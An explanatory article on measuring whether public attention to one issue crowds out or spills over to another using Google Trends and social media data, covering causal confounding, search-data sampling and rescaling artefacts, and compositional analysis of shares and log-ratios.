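# Can search and social media data show whether attention to one public issue changes attention to another?

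## What it means for attention to one issue to affect attention to another

People often claim that when one public issue gets more attention, another gets less. For example, they may say that a war draws attention away from climate change, or that a pandemic draws it away from nearly everything else. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) claims that fear that AI will end or take over humanity distracts people from the harm AI does now.

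Search engines and social networks keep records relevant to such claims. Attention here means what people look up, post, share or read about an issue, as counted in these kinds of records. Concern means how worried people are about an issue, or how important they think it is, and researchers usually measure it with surveys.

Much of the work with these records is done in two fields, infodemiology and computational social science. Gunther Eysenbach coined the word "infodemiology" in 2002, and the field developed within public health. Heumann and Steinhubl (2025), in *Associations Between Online Search Trends and Outpatient Visits for Common Medical Symptoms*, quote his definition of it as "the science of distribution and determinants of information in an electronic medium", with the aim of informing health policy. It covers both the supply of information, meaning how much the internet holds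 and how good it is, and the demand, meaning what people search for. Computational social science is broader and more loosely defined. Its researchers use large digital records to study any kind of social behaviour, from voting to gossip, and many of them come from computer science.

### The comparison behind the claim

Call the supposed cause issue A, and the issue that supposedly loses or gains by it issue B. To say that attention to A affects attention to B is to compare two versions of the same period. In one, attention to A rose. In the other it did not, and everything that was not a consequence of the rise stayed as it was. Write $B_t(a)$ for the attention that B would get in week $t$ if attention to A stood at level $a$. The effect of a rise from $a_0$ to $a_1$ is then

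$$B_t(a_1) - B_t(a_0).$$

The effect is called crowding out if it is negative, meaning that more attention to issue A causes less attention to issue B, and spillover if it is positive. It can depend on how much attention to A rises, whose attention is measured and how much time has passed, so a claim that doesn't specify these is hard to test. For example, attention to a war might crowd out attention to a famine for a week but leave the famine better known a month later.

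The effect of attention to issue A on attention to issue B is the difference between the attention B received and the attention it would have received if attention to A had not changed. Researchers can observe only the first, so they have to estimate the second, usually from the period just before the change. *What Shapes Perceptions of Climate Change?* (Weber, 2010) does this in an example about concern rather than attention. The proportion of Americans who called climate change a "very serious" problem was 47% in both 2006 and April 2008, but only 35% in October 2009, and Weber attributes the drop to the financial crisis. That may well be right, but those eighteen months also brought a new president and a fight in Congress over a climate bill, and nobody knows what the polls would have found without the crisis.

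### Event, coverage, attention and concern

"Did the pandemic distract people from climate change?" sounds like one question, but four different causes can stand at the front of it.

The first is the event itself. COVID-19 could change attention to climate in many ways, including some that have little to do with distraction. For example, lockdowns stopped marches and school strikes that people would have posted about. The total of all these effects is useful to someone who wants to know what pandemics do to climate politics, but it is a poor answer to whether reading about one issue makes people read less about another.

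News coverage is a separate cause, because newsrooms have their own limits. Zhu (1992), in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, reports that an American evening newscast at the time had about 22 minutes for 12 to 15 stories, and the front page of the *New York Times* held eight stories and a photograph. If an editor drops a climate story to make room for a virus story, people will read less about climate because there is less to read. One issue does crowd out the other, but this happens in the newsroom and would happen even if the audience had unlimited time and patience. News coverage also can't be used to measure public attention. Kwak, An and colleagues (2018), in *What We Read, What We Search*, compared fourteen months of news with Google searches in 193 countries. In 63.2% of them, the foreign country that the media covered most was not the one the public searched for most.

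The distraction claim is usually that attention to A itself reduces attention to B. For example, a person who spends the evening reading about A might skip an article about B that they would otherwise have read, even though the same articles were available either way. Attention usually rises because something happens or someone publishes something, so a researcher can easily measure the effect of an event or its coverage and report it as the effect of attention.

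The fourth cause is concern about A, which may not change when attention does. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19*, found that tweets with the word "climate" fell from 0.145% of all tweets with a British location to 0.064% once the pandemic began. But the 1,858 people they surveyed in both April 2019 and June 2020 thought climate change was almost exactly as serious the second time as the first.

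### Finite pools and spillovers

The oldest of the rival hypotheses concerns emotions. In 1991, Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer proposed that people have limited but renewable emotional resources for dealing with good and bad events, and therefore prefer those events to be spread out over time. Weber and others applied this idea to risk and called it the finite pool of worry. On this hypothesis, when people worry more about one threat, they worry less about others.

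Weber's main evidence is an experiment in which Argentine farmers planned their crops under two scenarios and rated several worries from 0 to 10 in each. The second scenario added a forecast of a bad La Niña season. Worry about the climate went up and worry about the political situation went down, although the political risk was the same in both. As Weber describes it, the forecast came second, so some of the shift could come from answering the same questions twice. The demonstration is still neat because so little else changed between the scenarios. In *Experience-based and description-based perceptions of long-term risk*, Weber (2006) used the hypothesis to warn that people who raise concern about global warming should take care not to lower concern about other risks.

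The finite pool of attention is a separate hypothesis from the finite pool of worry, and Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) compare the two in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*. It holds that attention to threats is limited, rather than distress about them. Weber argues that people can save or borrow money but not attention, and that each person has very little attention compared with what there is to know. One hypothesis can hold without the other, and in the pandemic data of Sisco and colleagues, attention to climate change fell but worry about it did not.

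Media researchers reached a similar idea through work on agenda-setting, the influence of news on which problems the public thinks important. Zhu argued that agenda-setting is a zero-sum game, because the public agenda can hold only so many issues and each new one displaces another. He cites the fixed length of the day, the limits of human information processing, and surveys in which people could name as many important problems as they liked but on average named no more than four or five. In his view, new channels do not help much, since a cable network adds hours of news but does not increase how much the audience can take in. His own test, though, related news coverage to the answers people gave pollsters about the country's most important problem. In the terms used here, that is an effect of coverage on concern, so it bears only indirectly on what people read or look up.

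The same test also showed spillover. Between June 1990 and April 1991, news about the federal budget deficit and news about the Gulf conflict each drew away people who had been concerned about the other, but both raised concern about the recession. Zhu attributes this to reporters covering the deficit or the war, who often speculated about the damage to the economy. Psychologists describe a similar effect on feelings, called affect generalization, in which worry about one threat extends to others. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* presents affect generalization and the finite pool of worry as directly competing explanations. Attention can spread simply because an article about one issue mentions another and some readers look it up.

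Crowding out and spillover can also happen at once, even in one person. Attention to A can leave someone less time for B but more reason to be curious about it. The difference defined above is the net effect, so an estimate near zero could mean that attention to A doesn't affect attention to B, or that two sizeable effects cancel.

### Why a finite total does not settle the matter

It is tempting to argue that attention is finite, so A's gain must be B's loss. But the pool holds more than A and B. If R is everything else that people attend to, and the total is fixed, then

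$$\Delta B = -\Delta A - \Delta R,$$

where $\Delta$ means the change in each. All of A's gain can come out of R, and R is enormous. It contains sport, celebrities, shopping and every other public issue, as well as the money and family troubles that Weber names as competitors of climate change. It contains idle time as well. Zhu ran into this difficulty himself. He had to assume that the deficit, the war and the recession competed only with one another, although together they made up just 40% of the answers in the polls, and he called the assumption unrealistic.

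In the British tweets, the fixed total explains little of the fall in climate's share. From March to August 2020, 1.511% of all tweets contained the word "covid". If these had displaced tweets on all other subjects in equal proportion, the share containing "climate" would have fallen from 0.145% to about 0.143%. It fell to 0.064%. The word "covid" alone misses many tweets about the pandemic, but even if the true share were ten times as high, a proportional loss would have left climate at about 0.123%. So something else reduced climate's share in particular. Perhaps the people who used to tweet about climate were the ones most preoccupied with the virus, which would be real crowding out. Or perhaps the year before had unusually many events to tweet about. Evensen and colleagues list the youth strikes, the Extinction Rebellion protests and the Australian wildfires among the events between their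 two surveys.

The total amount of attention can also change. In *Competing for a Finite Pool of Attention in Social Media*, Kalashi, Badie-Modiri and colleagues (2026) used 645.5 million reposts to follow users of the social network Bluesky through four windows of about three months each, before and after the war between Iran, the United States and Israel broke out on 28 February 2026. They point out that people who already followed other conflicts may switch to a new war (reallocation), and people who had ignored conflicts may start to follow it (activation), while some of the old audience drops out (contraction). A chart of total posts about the war would look much the same whichever of these dominated.

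When a new war broke out, nearly half of the Bluesky users whose conflict reposts had been mainly about Russia and Ukraine switched to reposting mainly about the new war. Those who had followed Israel and Palestine were more likely to keep that interest. People who reposted more about the new war also tended to repost more about older subjects, so much of the new attention came from extra activity. The losses appear in each issue's share of a user's reposts. For the average user, the new war's share rose by 2.18 percentage points at the outbreak, the Israel–Palestine share rose by 0.30, and the share of non-political posts rose by 1.50. The Russia–Ukraine share fell by less than a tenth of a point, and nearly all of the loss, 3.90 points, was in the mixed category of other politics.

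Whether the war "took attention from other issues" therefore depends on the choice of B. Over the same three months, a campaigner for Palestine would have seen attention rise, while a campaigner for, say, housing would have seen it fall. But these are changes from one window to the next, and they do not by themselves show that the war caused them. Israel is a party to both conflicts, so the same events in the region could have produced news about each. Attention to Israel–Palestine might then have risen without any interest spilling over from the Iran war.

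### News as a common cause

A small diagram makes that last possibility easier to think about. It has three labels, "news", "attention to A" and "attention to B", and an arrow from one to another means that a change in the first would change the second. Arrows run from "news" to both "attention to A" and "attention to B". The dispute is over whether there is also an arrow from "attention to A" to "attention to B".

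Without the third arrow, attention to A and attention to B would still be correlated, because news affects both. News is then a confounder, something that affects both A and B and so links them even if neither affects the other. The correlation can be positive or negative. Attention to both issues can rise because one story involves both, or because an election that had drawn attention away from them is over, and either pattern looks like spillover. When coverage of A displaces coverage of B, attention to A rises as attention to B falls. This looks like the effect of readers' limited attention, even if they would have read about both. A researcher who has only the raw correlation cannot tell whether it is biased upward or downward.

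News is the most obvious confounder, but there are others. Heumann and Steinhubl report that American searches for "cough" grew by 208% between 2004 and 2019, while visits to doctors for coughs fell by 41.5%. Perhaps people found reassurance online and stayed at home. But Heumann and Steinhubl also raise the possibility that many people searched because they could not afford a doctor. In that case, cost drove both trends, and searching may not have kept anyone from seeing a doctor. On a social network, free time can also be a confounder, because a user who has more of it one month will repost more about every issue.

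The three-arrow diagram also needs an arrow from attention to A back to news. Kwak and colleagues note that outlets monitor views, likes and retweets. Attention to A can therefore lead to more coverage of A.

Identification refers to the assumptions under which a causal effect can be inferred from a given kind of data. Inferring the effect from a simple correlation requires assuming that nothing else affects attention to both issues. Inferring it from a comparison with last month requires assuming that attention to B would otherwise have stayed the same. Collecting more data does not fix a false assumption. Kalashi and colleagues fitted a regression to data from 986,288 users and found that each additional repost about Israel–Palestine was associated with 2.166 additional reposts about the new war, with a 95% interval from 1.679 to 2.653. This estimate of the association is precise, but it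 would be just as precise if the news had caused both kinds of reposts.

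## Building a measure of attention from searches and posts

Estimating how attention to one issue affects attention to another requires a daily or weekly figure for each. To get these figures from searches, researchers mostly use Google Trends, a free website that covers searches since 2004. *The (mis)use of Google Trends data in the social sciences* (Hölzl, Keusch and Sajons) reviewed 360 studies that relied on it, 60% of which used searches to measure public interest in an issue. The large majority of the studies never tested whether their search terms measured the right thing, or whether a second download would give the same data.

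### How Google Trends turns searches into numbers

Google's help page outlines the calculation. Google takes a sample of searches, finds what proportion of them match a term, and rescales the results so that the highest point on the chart is 100. Suppose the sample for week $t$ holds $n_t$ searches from the chosen place, and $k_{it}$ of them match term $i$. The term's share is $s_{it} = k_{it}/n_t$, and the number on the chart is

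$$G_{it} = \text{round}\left(100 \times \frac{s_{it}}{s_{\max}}\right),$$

where $s_{\max}$ is the largest share that any term in the request reached in any week. The chart therefore never shows how many searches people made, and using shares creates trade-offs of its own. If too few people searched for a term, Google reports a zero, and it keeps the threshold secret.

Because the scale depends on the peak, old numbers change when a new peak arrives. Varian, in *Can Google Trends Data Be Replicated?*, gives an example. Values of 1,000 and 2,000 appear as 50 and 100, but if the next value is 3,000, a new download shows 33, 67 and 100. When two issues share a chart, this rescaling can make one seem to crowd out the other when it hasn't. If B stands at 50 in a download from May, and in June attention to A climbs to twice the previous maximum while attention to B stays the same, a new download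 will show B at 25 in both months. Adding the June figure to the May file will then make attention to B appear to halve in the same week that A surged.

Rounding is a bigger problem when one term is much rarer than the other. In this invented example, searches for "AI extinction" grow fivefold in a week:

| Term | Searches per million, weeks 1 and 2 | Chart with both terms | Chart with one term |
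|---|---|---|---|
| "ChatGPT" | 5,000 and 4,500 | 100 and 90 | 100 and 90 |
| "AI extinction" | 4 and 20 | 0 and 0 | 20 and 100 |

On the shared chart, the rare term's true values are 0.08 and 0.4, and both round to zero. West (2020), in *Calibration of Google Trends Time Series*, found the same problem with Bavarian towns. Munich gets about 2% as many searches as "facebook", and the small town of Arnstorf gets about 0.003%. On a chart with Munich, Arnstorf's line was zero throughout 2019. Rounding can also exaggerate growth. A rise from 1.4 to 1.6 is 14%, but the chart shows a doubling from 1 to 2.

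West links the rare term to the common one through terms of intermediate popularity. If the rare term peaks at 20 beside a second term at 100, the second peaks at 20 beside a third, and the third peaks at 10 beside the common term, then the rare term's peak is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.4%, of the common term's, which a direct comparison would round to zero. Each link adds rounding error, because a 10 on the chart could be anything from 9.5 to 10.5. West's software therefore looks for the chain with the least error.

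On 24 July 2025, Google (2025) announced an API, which lets programs request the data directly and would make much of this unnecessary. It uses the same scale for every request, so researchers can combine dozens of terms and add new weeks without downloading the old ones again. The numbers are still relative. The API goes back only 1,800 days, which in early December 2026 means the end of 2021, so it can't show how the pandemic began. According to its sign-up page, Google is testing the API with a limited set of developers, and Urman, Hannák and Baumann (2026), in *GoogleTrendArchive*, had to collect their data from the website instead. The website now compares eight terms at a time, up from five.

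### Choosing terms or topics

Google Trends reports data for either a search term or a topic. A term covers searches that contain its words, in any order and alongside any others. A topic also covers synonyms, misspellings and translations, so researchers usually use topics to compare countries that speak different languages.

The drawback of topics is that Google does not publish what goes into them. Springer, Strzelecki and colleagues (2025), in *Setting trends with google*, found two topics whose names differ only in capitalization, "Organ donation" and "organ donation", but whose curves are clearly different. Worldwide interest in the lowercase topic fell sharply at the end of 2016, but searches for the plain term did not. A researcher who used only the topic could easily have looked for a cause in that winter's news.

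Terms are more transparent but easier to misread. In the dispute over AI, "AI safety" can mean preventing human extinction or stopping a chatbot from giving a teenager dangerous advice. "AI risk" is also ambiguous, because European law has a category of "high-risk" AI that includes software for sorting job applications. Both terms mix issue A with issue B, so a rise in either is weak evidence of which one people had in mind. "AI jobs" would be a poor measure of worry about unemployment, since many people who search for it are presumably looking for a job in AI. The lists of related searches on Google Trends help to catch such problems.

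One search term is rarely enough to measure attention to an issue. Hölzl and colleagues point out that people curious about the pandemic might have typed "coronavirus", "covid" or "pandemic", so a change in vocabulary can look like a change in interest. Combining several terms in one request reduces this problem and also lifts rare searches above Google's threshold. Google Trends now has a panel where Google's Gemini model suggests up to eight terms for a subject. The panel is a convenient source of ideas, but Google warns that the suggestions may be inaccurate, and researchers still have to justify each one.

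Researchers should also choose the search terms before looking at the result. Google Flu Trends, which Google launched in 2008 to estimate flu from searches, shows why. Its engineers compared 50 million common searches with past flu records and kept the few dozen that fitted best. With that many candidates, some will fit only because they are popular in winter, and the engineers had to weed out searches about high school basketball. *The Parable of Google Flu* (David Lazer and colleagues, 2014) reports that the tool missed the first wave of swine flu in 2009 and that its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. The paper attributes part of the error to Google's changes to its search page, such as suggesting further searches, which can raise the number of searches without any more illness. Someone who tries many terms for issue B and keeps those that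 fall when A rises is repeating the engineers' mistake of choosing terms by how well they fit.

The meaning of a search term can also change. Until recently, "super intelligence" was a reasonable term for tracking attention to existential risk from AI, since it referred to machines far more capable than people. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order telling US agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" for all AI in official communications (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The president's science adviser got 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). Someone who searches for the phrase now, such as a contractor, may have seen it on a government form and have no interest in existential risk.

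Researchers can measure the drift in posts by reading random samples from before and after the change. Suppose 1,000 posts a week used the phrase before the order, and 60% of them were about existential risk. If 3,000 use it afterwards but only 15% are about existential risk, the relevant posts have fallen from 600 to 450 while the raw count has tripled. Nobody outside Google can read a sample of searches like this, so the safest course with searches is to drop the phrase for the whole period and use terms that the order did not affect.

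### Choosing the place and the interval

Crowding out might last only a few days, which monthly data would hide. But daily counts are more likely to fall below the privacy threshold, and the website provides daily data only for periods of up to about nine months. It provides weekly data for periods of up to five years and monthly data for longer ones. For a rare term in a large country, weekly data are often the best compromise.

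The threshold is a bigger problem in smaller places. *Identifying the geographic leading edge of Lyme disease in the United States* reports annual search figures for 206 American media markets, downloaded on 30 separate days. For "tick bite", 30 of the markets had no figures in any download. In others, figures appeared in only some downloads, and a few were implausibly high. Averaging only the figures that appear tends to overstate rare searches, because they are most likely to clear the threshold in samples where they happen to be overrepresented.

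In *Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing*, Djorno, Santillana and Yang (2025) dealt with the zeros by grouping flu-related searches that rose and fell together, then smoothing the combined series. Raw Google data made their forecasts of American flu admissions worse than using no search data, but the processed data improved them by 58%. Smoothing needs more care in a study of crowding out, because an ordinary moving average can delay a peak, and methods that use later weeks to smooth earlier ones can make attention to B appear to fall before attention to A has risen.

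### Downloading the same data repeatedly

The same Google Trends request will return different numbers on different days, because Google draws a new sample each day. Cebrián and Domenech (2022), in *Is Google Trends a quality data source?*, requested the same monthly series for four Austrian cities on six days within a month. The correlations between the first download and the later ones ranged from 0.79 to 0.94. The problem nearly disappears for much more common searches. Other researchers found correlations of at least 0.99 between 24 downloads for "jobs".

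The difference follows from how sampling works. If a term appears $k$ times in a week's sample, its random error is roughly $1/\sqrt{k}$ of its value, and averaging $m$ independent downloads reduces this to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{mk}}.$$

A term that appears 200 times has an error of about 7%, and one that appears 20 times has an error of about 22%. Ten downloads reduce the rarer term's error to 7%, but reducing it to 2% would take 125. Requests made on the same day return the same stored result, as Djorno and colleagues explain, so 125 downloads would take about four months.

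In *Simulating the inconsistencies of Google Trends data*, Cebrián and Domenech imitated Google's procedure for terms with these two frequencies. The average of ten downloads for the common term had a correlation of 0.997 with the true series. The correlation for the rare term was lower, even after twenty downloads. Averaging also flattened the rare term's curve, from a range of 18 to 100 in a single download to a range of 27 to 81. This happened because random sampling put the peak of 100 in different months in different downloads. A new download is therefore not comparable with an average of older ones, and adding one to the end of the series would create a false jump or fall.

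These errors can change a study's conclusion. *Reliability of Google Trends* reports that the correlation between searches in Italian regions and COVID-19 infections changed substantially depending on the day the data were downloaded. Researchers can check for this problem by running the whole analysis separately on each download and comparing the estimated effects.

Averaging might not remove a newer source of error. Google now says on its help page that it adds small random fluctuations to protect privacy, and that these are most visible for terms with little or no search interest. The older version of the page doesn't mention them. Averaging will shrink this noise if Google generates it anew for each download, but not if it adds the same noise every time. In that case, a small spike in a rare term could persist through a hundred downloads even if nobody had searched for it.

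### Joining periods

Daily data for a period longer than nine months require several downloads, each with its own peak of 100. The usual way to join them is to let them overlap. Suppose the first covers January to September, the second covers August to the following April, and in the two shared months the first averages 40 and the second 80. Multiplying the second by 0.5 puts both on one scale. In general the factor is

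$$c = \frac{\text{average of the first download in the overlap}}{\text{average of the second download in the overlap}}.$$

Any error in $c$ carries over to every later value. If $c$ is 10% too low, attention appears to drop permanently by 10% at the join, and such a drop in B could easily be mistaken for crowding out. The overlap should therefore be long and well away from the event under study. A single download of weekly data for the whole period provides a check on the level. *Google Trends in Infodemiology and Infoveillance* advises against separate downloads for each year when one would be enough.

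Other breaks come from Google, which notes on its charts that it improved data collection at the start of 2016, 2017 and 2022 but does not say what changed. *Infodemiologists Beware* compared downloads from Google's separate interface for health research and found that data from 1 January 2022 onwards were not comparable with earlier data. Djorno and colleagues found 40% more zeros in their dataset at the start of 2024, a change that Google had not announced. Researchers should mark these dates on a long series before interpreting its turning points.

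*Digital data analysis in infodemiological studies* (Cruvinel, Jorge and Lotto, 2026) lists what a study needs to report so that others can repeat it, including the download date, place, period, language, category and filters, and whether each request was for a term or a topic. The raw files are also worth keeping, since the same request may return different data later.

### Two surges in 2025

On 5 June 2025, Google Trends showed a sharp rise in searches for "AI risk" and "AI safety". They stayed high until 1 August and on 2 August fell back to their earlier path of steady growth. Nobody knows what caused the rise, or whether people made the searches, so it isn't safe to treat those 58 days as a sudden rise in attention to one issue and look for its effect on attention to another.

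One proposed cause is a consultation on high-risk AI that the European Commission opened on 6 June, a day after the jump. Six weeks from then is 18 July, two weeks before the fall. A technical consultation also seems unlikely to have moved worldwide searches this much. The searches rose abruptly, held their level and dropped in a day, as if someone had switched something on and off, whereas public interest in a news story usually peaks and fades.

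Unrelated terms can show whether the fault lies with Google's data as a whole. Write the reported share of term $i$ as

$$\log s_{it} = \log a_{it} + d_t + e_{it},$$

where $a_{it}$ is the share of searches that people really made for it, $d_t$ is a distortion that affects all terms alike, and $e_{it}$ is a distortion or random error in that term alone. Subtracting the average change in a set of unrelated terms removes $d_t$. For example, if "AI risk" rose by 80% and the unrelated terms by 75%, the rise peculiar to "AI risk" is 1.80/1.75, or about 3%. The unrelated terms should be about as rare as "AI risk", because changes to the sample, threshold or noise affect rare terms most. There should be a few dozen of them, and the researcher should choose them before looking at their curves.

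If they did not rise, that rules out a general distortion but leaves $e_{it}$, such as software that sent the same few phrases to Google thousands of times. Other comparisons can narrow this down:

| What rose between 5 June and 1 August | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Unrelated rare terms, by a similar factor | A change in Google's sampling or processing |
| Other phrases with the same words, such as "food safety" and "credit risk" | Software working through a list of phrases, or a change in how Google matches words |
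| "AI risk" and "AI safety", but no close synonyms, translations, Wikipedia articles or posts | Automated searches for those two phrases |
| Synonyms and translations, along with reading and posting about the subject | Real interest |

Google Trends data may include automated searches. Google says on its help page that it filters out the vast majority of irregular activity but deliberately keeps some, because removing it would alert those responsible that they had been detected. It also says that Google Trends excludes searches made by its own AI Mode and AI Overviews, which can run many searches to answer one question. The page does not say that searches by other companies' AI agents are excluded.

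Searches for terms other than "AI risk" have also jumped. Muindi's *'Science policy' Google searches spiked in 2025* shows searches for "science policy" rising sharply in August 2025 and staying high until the end of the year, well above related terms such as "citizen science". *could query fan outs impact google trends demand data*, by the marketing agency Assertive Media, describes a near-vertical rise in searches for "seo" (search engine optimisation) in 2025 and 2026. The agency suspects that the data includes searches by AI systems. It has no direct evidence, and Google's stated exclusion counts against the theory as it applies to Google's own systems. Still, marketers use a lot of software that searches for phrases like "seo".

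The surges of mid-October 2025 look different because they affected unrelated terms. TickerTrends' *Correcting the Signal* reports that searches for everything from consumer brands to new technologies jumped at the same time and in the same shape, and attributes this to a change in Google's sampling or scaling. A shared distortion would produce that pattern. But TickerTrends sells search data and was advertising its correction, and it published neither the list of terms nor the size of the jump. Its account is a good reason to check search data from October 2025, but it doesn't provide enough evidence to adjust them.

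To check for this, a researcher can download search data for a few dozen unrelated terms for that month and compare them with any files saved at the time, in case Google has since repaired the data. Urman and colleagues' archive provides a second check. It records 7.6 million sudden rises in searches that Google's separate "Trending Now" page listed between November 2024 and January 2026. If the unrelated terms did jump together, the researcher should drop those days or subtract the common change. Otherwise the artefact will make attention to A and B rise together, which will look like spillover.

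### When people ask a chatbot instead

People can also stop searching for an issue while remaining interested in it. Ben-Zion, Michaeli and Finkelstein (2026), in *From search to GenAI queries*, studied searches for physics concepts in more than 20 countries from 2022 to 2025. Searches for most of the concepts declined, as did views of the matching Wikipedia pages, though both still followed the academic year. Students were presumably still interested in physics, and Ben-Zion and colleagues interpret the decline as a shift to AI tools. The timing fits, since chatbots became able to explain physics in the same period, but the researchers did not observe students' conversations with them.

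Google now shows AI answers to many searches. For *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) sent the same 12,000 queries to Google in 2024 and 2025. In the United States, the share that received an AI answer rose from 42% to 67%. Across all countries in 2025, 60% of queries phrased as questions received one, but only 12% of those meant to find a particular website did. Google Trends still counts the first search, but a person satisfied with the AI answer doesn't search again or open a Wikipedia article. So a fall in both searches and Wikipedia views is weak evidence that people have lost interest.

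The spread of chatbots especially complicates measuring attention in the dispute over AI, because it gives people a reason to look up whether AI is dangerous and also leads them to ask a chatbot other questions instead of using a search engine. If people start asking chatbots "what is algorithmic bias" but still use Google to look up the latest warning of extinction, attention to present harms will seem to fall as attention to existential risk rises, even if neither issue affected the other. One precaution is to check whether searches for unrelated questions of the same form, such as "what is inflation", decline at the same rate.

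### Collecting posts

Posts avoid some of the problems with search data, since researchers can read them, count the people who wrote them and see what else those people post about. But a few very active users or automated accounts can produce much of the total, so it helps to count distinct users as well as posts. People also move between networks, so a fall in posts about an issue on X may only mean that those who cared about it have left.

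Social media data is harder to get than it was when Twitter let academics download up to ten million tweets a month for free. The company, now X, ended free research access in 2023. Reddit began to charge large users of its data that year and restricted Pushshift, the archive behind many academic studies. Meta closed CrowdTangle, its tool for tracking public posts on Facebook and Instagram, in August 2024. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, includes how often people viewed a post, which is a closer measure of what people read than a count of posts or shares. Researchers have to apply for access and analyze the data in a controlled environment. TikTok has an API for approved researchers in the United States and Europe, with daily limits. Anyone can record public posts and reposts on Bluesky as they appear, so projects as large as Kalashi and colleagues' do not need the company's permission.

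Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to share data with researchers who study "systemic risks" there, including risks to elections, public health and fundamental rights. At the end of 2025 the rule covered X, Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and Google Search, but not Reddit or Bluesky. Qualifying researchers can request public data, and since 29 October 2025 those approved by a national regulator can also request internal data. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data.

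Internal data could include the actual number of searches for a term, which would remove the rounding and much of the guesswork about sampling. A researcher who wanted this data from Google would first have to convince a regulator that the study concerns a systemic risk in the EU. That might be easier for a study of attention to election misinformation than for one of attention to human extinction.

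## Choosing between counts and shares

Researchers can count posts, but for searches Google Trends gives them only shares. The same data can show crowding out in one unit and none in the other. In this invented example, posts about existential risk from AI rise elevenfold in a month:

| | Month 1 | Month 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Posts on existential risk | 100 | 1,100 |
| Posts on present harms | 200 | 220 |
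| All other posts | 9,700 | 9,700 |
| Present harms as a share of all posts | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Present harms as a share of AI posts | 66.7% | 16.7% |

The number of posts on present harms rises by 10%. Their share of all posts stays near 2.0%, because the total also grows by about 10%, from 10,000 to 11,020. Their share of AI posts falls by three quarters, entirely because of new posts about existential risk. Someone who believes that existential risk crowds out present harms could accurately cite the last row, and an opponent could just as accurately cite the second.

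Counts can mislead too. If the network had doubled its users that month, posts on present harms might have doubled as well, from 200 to 400. A rise to only 220 would then hide a large fall in posts per user.

On a social network that is losing users, posts about an issue can become fewer while their share of all posts grows. Biologists have the same problem with gene data. Lovell, Pawlowsky-Glahn and colleagues (2015), in *Proportionality*, analysed 3,031 kinds of messenger RNA, the molecules that carry instructions from genes, in yeast cells deprived of a nutrient. Over the first three hours, 1,399 kinds became scarcer while their share of the total rose, because the total fell faster.

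### Why shares move against each other

Suppose a researcher divides all posts among $D$ issues, with shares $s_1, \dots, s_D$ that add up to one. The sum never changes, so its covariance with any one share is zero:

$$\text{Var}(s_1) + \text{Cov}(s_1, s_2) + \dots + \text{Cov}(s_1, s_D) = 0.$$

Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to rise together and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. If $s_1$ varies, its variance is positive, so its covariances with the other shares must add up to a negative number. At least one other share must therefore tend to fall when $s_1$ rises, whatever people are interested in. If a researcher divides AI posts into only two shares, existential risk and present harms, the correlation between them will always be exactly −1, so it is not evidence of a trade-off.

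With more than two issues, the strength of the effect depends on how large the shares are. Suppose the total is fixed and each post lands on an issue at random, with probability $p_1$ for issue A and $p_2$ for issue B. Neither issue affects the other, but as Greenacre, Grunsky and colleagues (2022) show in *Aitchison’s Compositional Data Analysis 40 Years On*, the correlation between their counts, and so between their shares, is

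$$-\sqrt{\frac{p_1 p_2}{(1-p_1)(1-p_2)}}.$$

If the two issues make up 0.4 and 0.3 of the total, the correlation is −0.53. If they make up 0.01 and 0.02, as in the first month of the example, it is −0.014. Collecting more posts doesn't change the correlation, because the total number of posts isn't in the formula. Searches for most public issues are a tiny part of all searches, so this problem hardly affects them, but it can be severe when the total includes only a few issues.

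Changing what the total includes can reverse the correlation between two shares. In 6,799 soil samples from Northern Ireland, Greenacre and colleagues found a correlation of 0.479 between lanthanum and yttrium as shares of 52 elements. When they were calculated as shares of the nine rare earth elements alone, the correlation was −0.344. An analyst who discards posts judged irrelevant before calculating shares could likewise reverse the correlation between two public issues' shares of attention.

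Shares can also create false spillover. If a World Cup adds 2,500 posts about football to the first month of the example, existential risk falls from 1.0% of posts to 0.8% and present harms fall from 2.0% to 1.6%. Both shares rise again after the final, so they move together even though the number of posts about each issue has not changed.

When the total is a real limit, a negative correlation can reflect a real trade-off. Greenacre and Erb (2026), in *The statistical analysis of complete compositional data*, use the 24-hour day as their main example, where an extra hour of work leaves one less hour for everything else. Among 980 people in a British time-use survey, hours of work and hours of leisure had a correlation of −0.590. But this correlation compares different people, many of them over 60 with more leisure and less work, so it doesn't show what one person would give up to work more.

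Posts have no such fixed total, because users can post more. Greenacre and Erb suggest that adding another category can sometimes restore the missing information about size. In a study of reading, that category would be the time people spent on everything else.

### What log-ratios solve

In 1982, the statistician John Aitchison proposed replacing shares with the logarithms of their ratios. For issue B and some reference R, the log-ratio is

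$$\log\left(\frac{B}{R}\right) = \log B - \log R.$$

The log-ratio of two quantities is the same for counts and shares, because the total cancels out, and it doesn't depend on what else is in the dataset. For example, two analysts who included different sets of elements from the same soil samples would get the same log-ratio for lanthanum and yttrium.

A ratio doesn't show which of its two parts changed. In the example, the ratio of posts on present harms to posts on existential risk falls from 2 to 0.2. It would fall by the same amount if posts on existential risk had stayed at 100 and posts on present harms had dropped from 200 to 20. So a log-ratio of B to A can't distinguish crowding out from growth in A alone.

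A better reference is something that A does not affect and that stays roughly constant. With such a reference, the log-ratio rises and falls with B, as Greenacre and colleagues point out. In the example, "all other posts" works perfectly, and the ratio of present-harms posts to all other posts rises by 10%. With real data, a researcher who has only shares can't check whether the reference stayed constant and needs some outside reason to believe it did.

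Dividing both issues by the same unstable reference brings back false spillover. Suppose the logarithms of A and B (the two issues) and R (the reference) vary independently, each with variance $\sigma^2$. Then $\log(A/R)$ and $\log(B/R)$ each have variance $2\sigma^2$, and their covariance is $\sigma^2$ because they share the variation in R. Their correlation is therefore 0.5, even though A and B are unrelated. *Compositional Covariance Shrinkage and Regularised Partial Correlations* (2022) examines a related worst case, in which two unrelated quantities out of three have a partial correlation of 0.69, which falls to 0.001 with 770 quantities.

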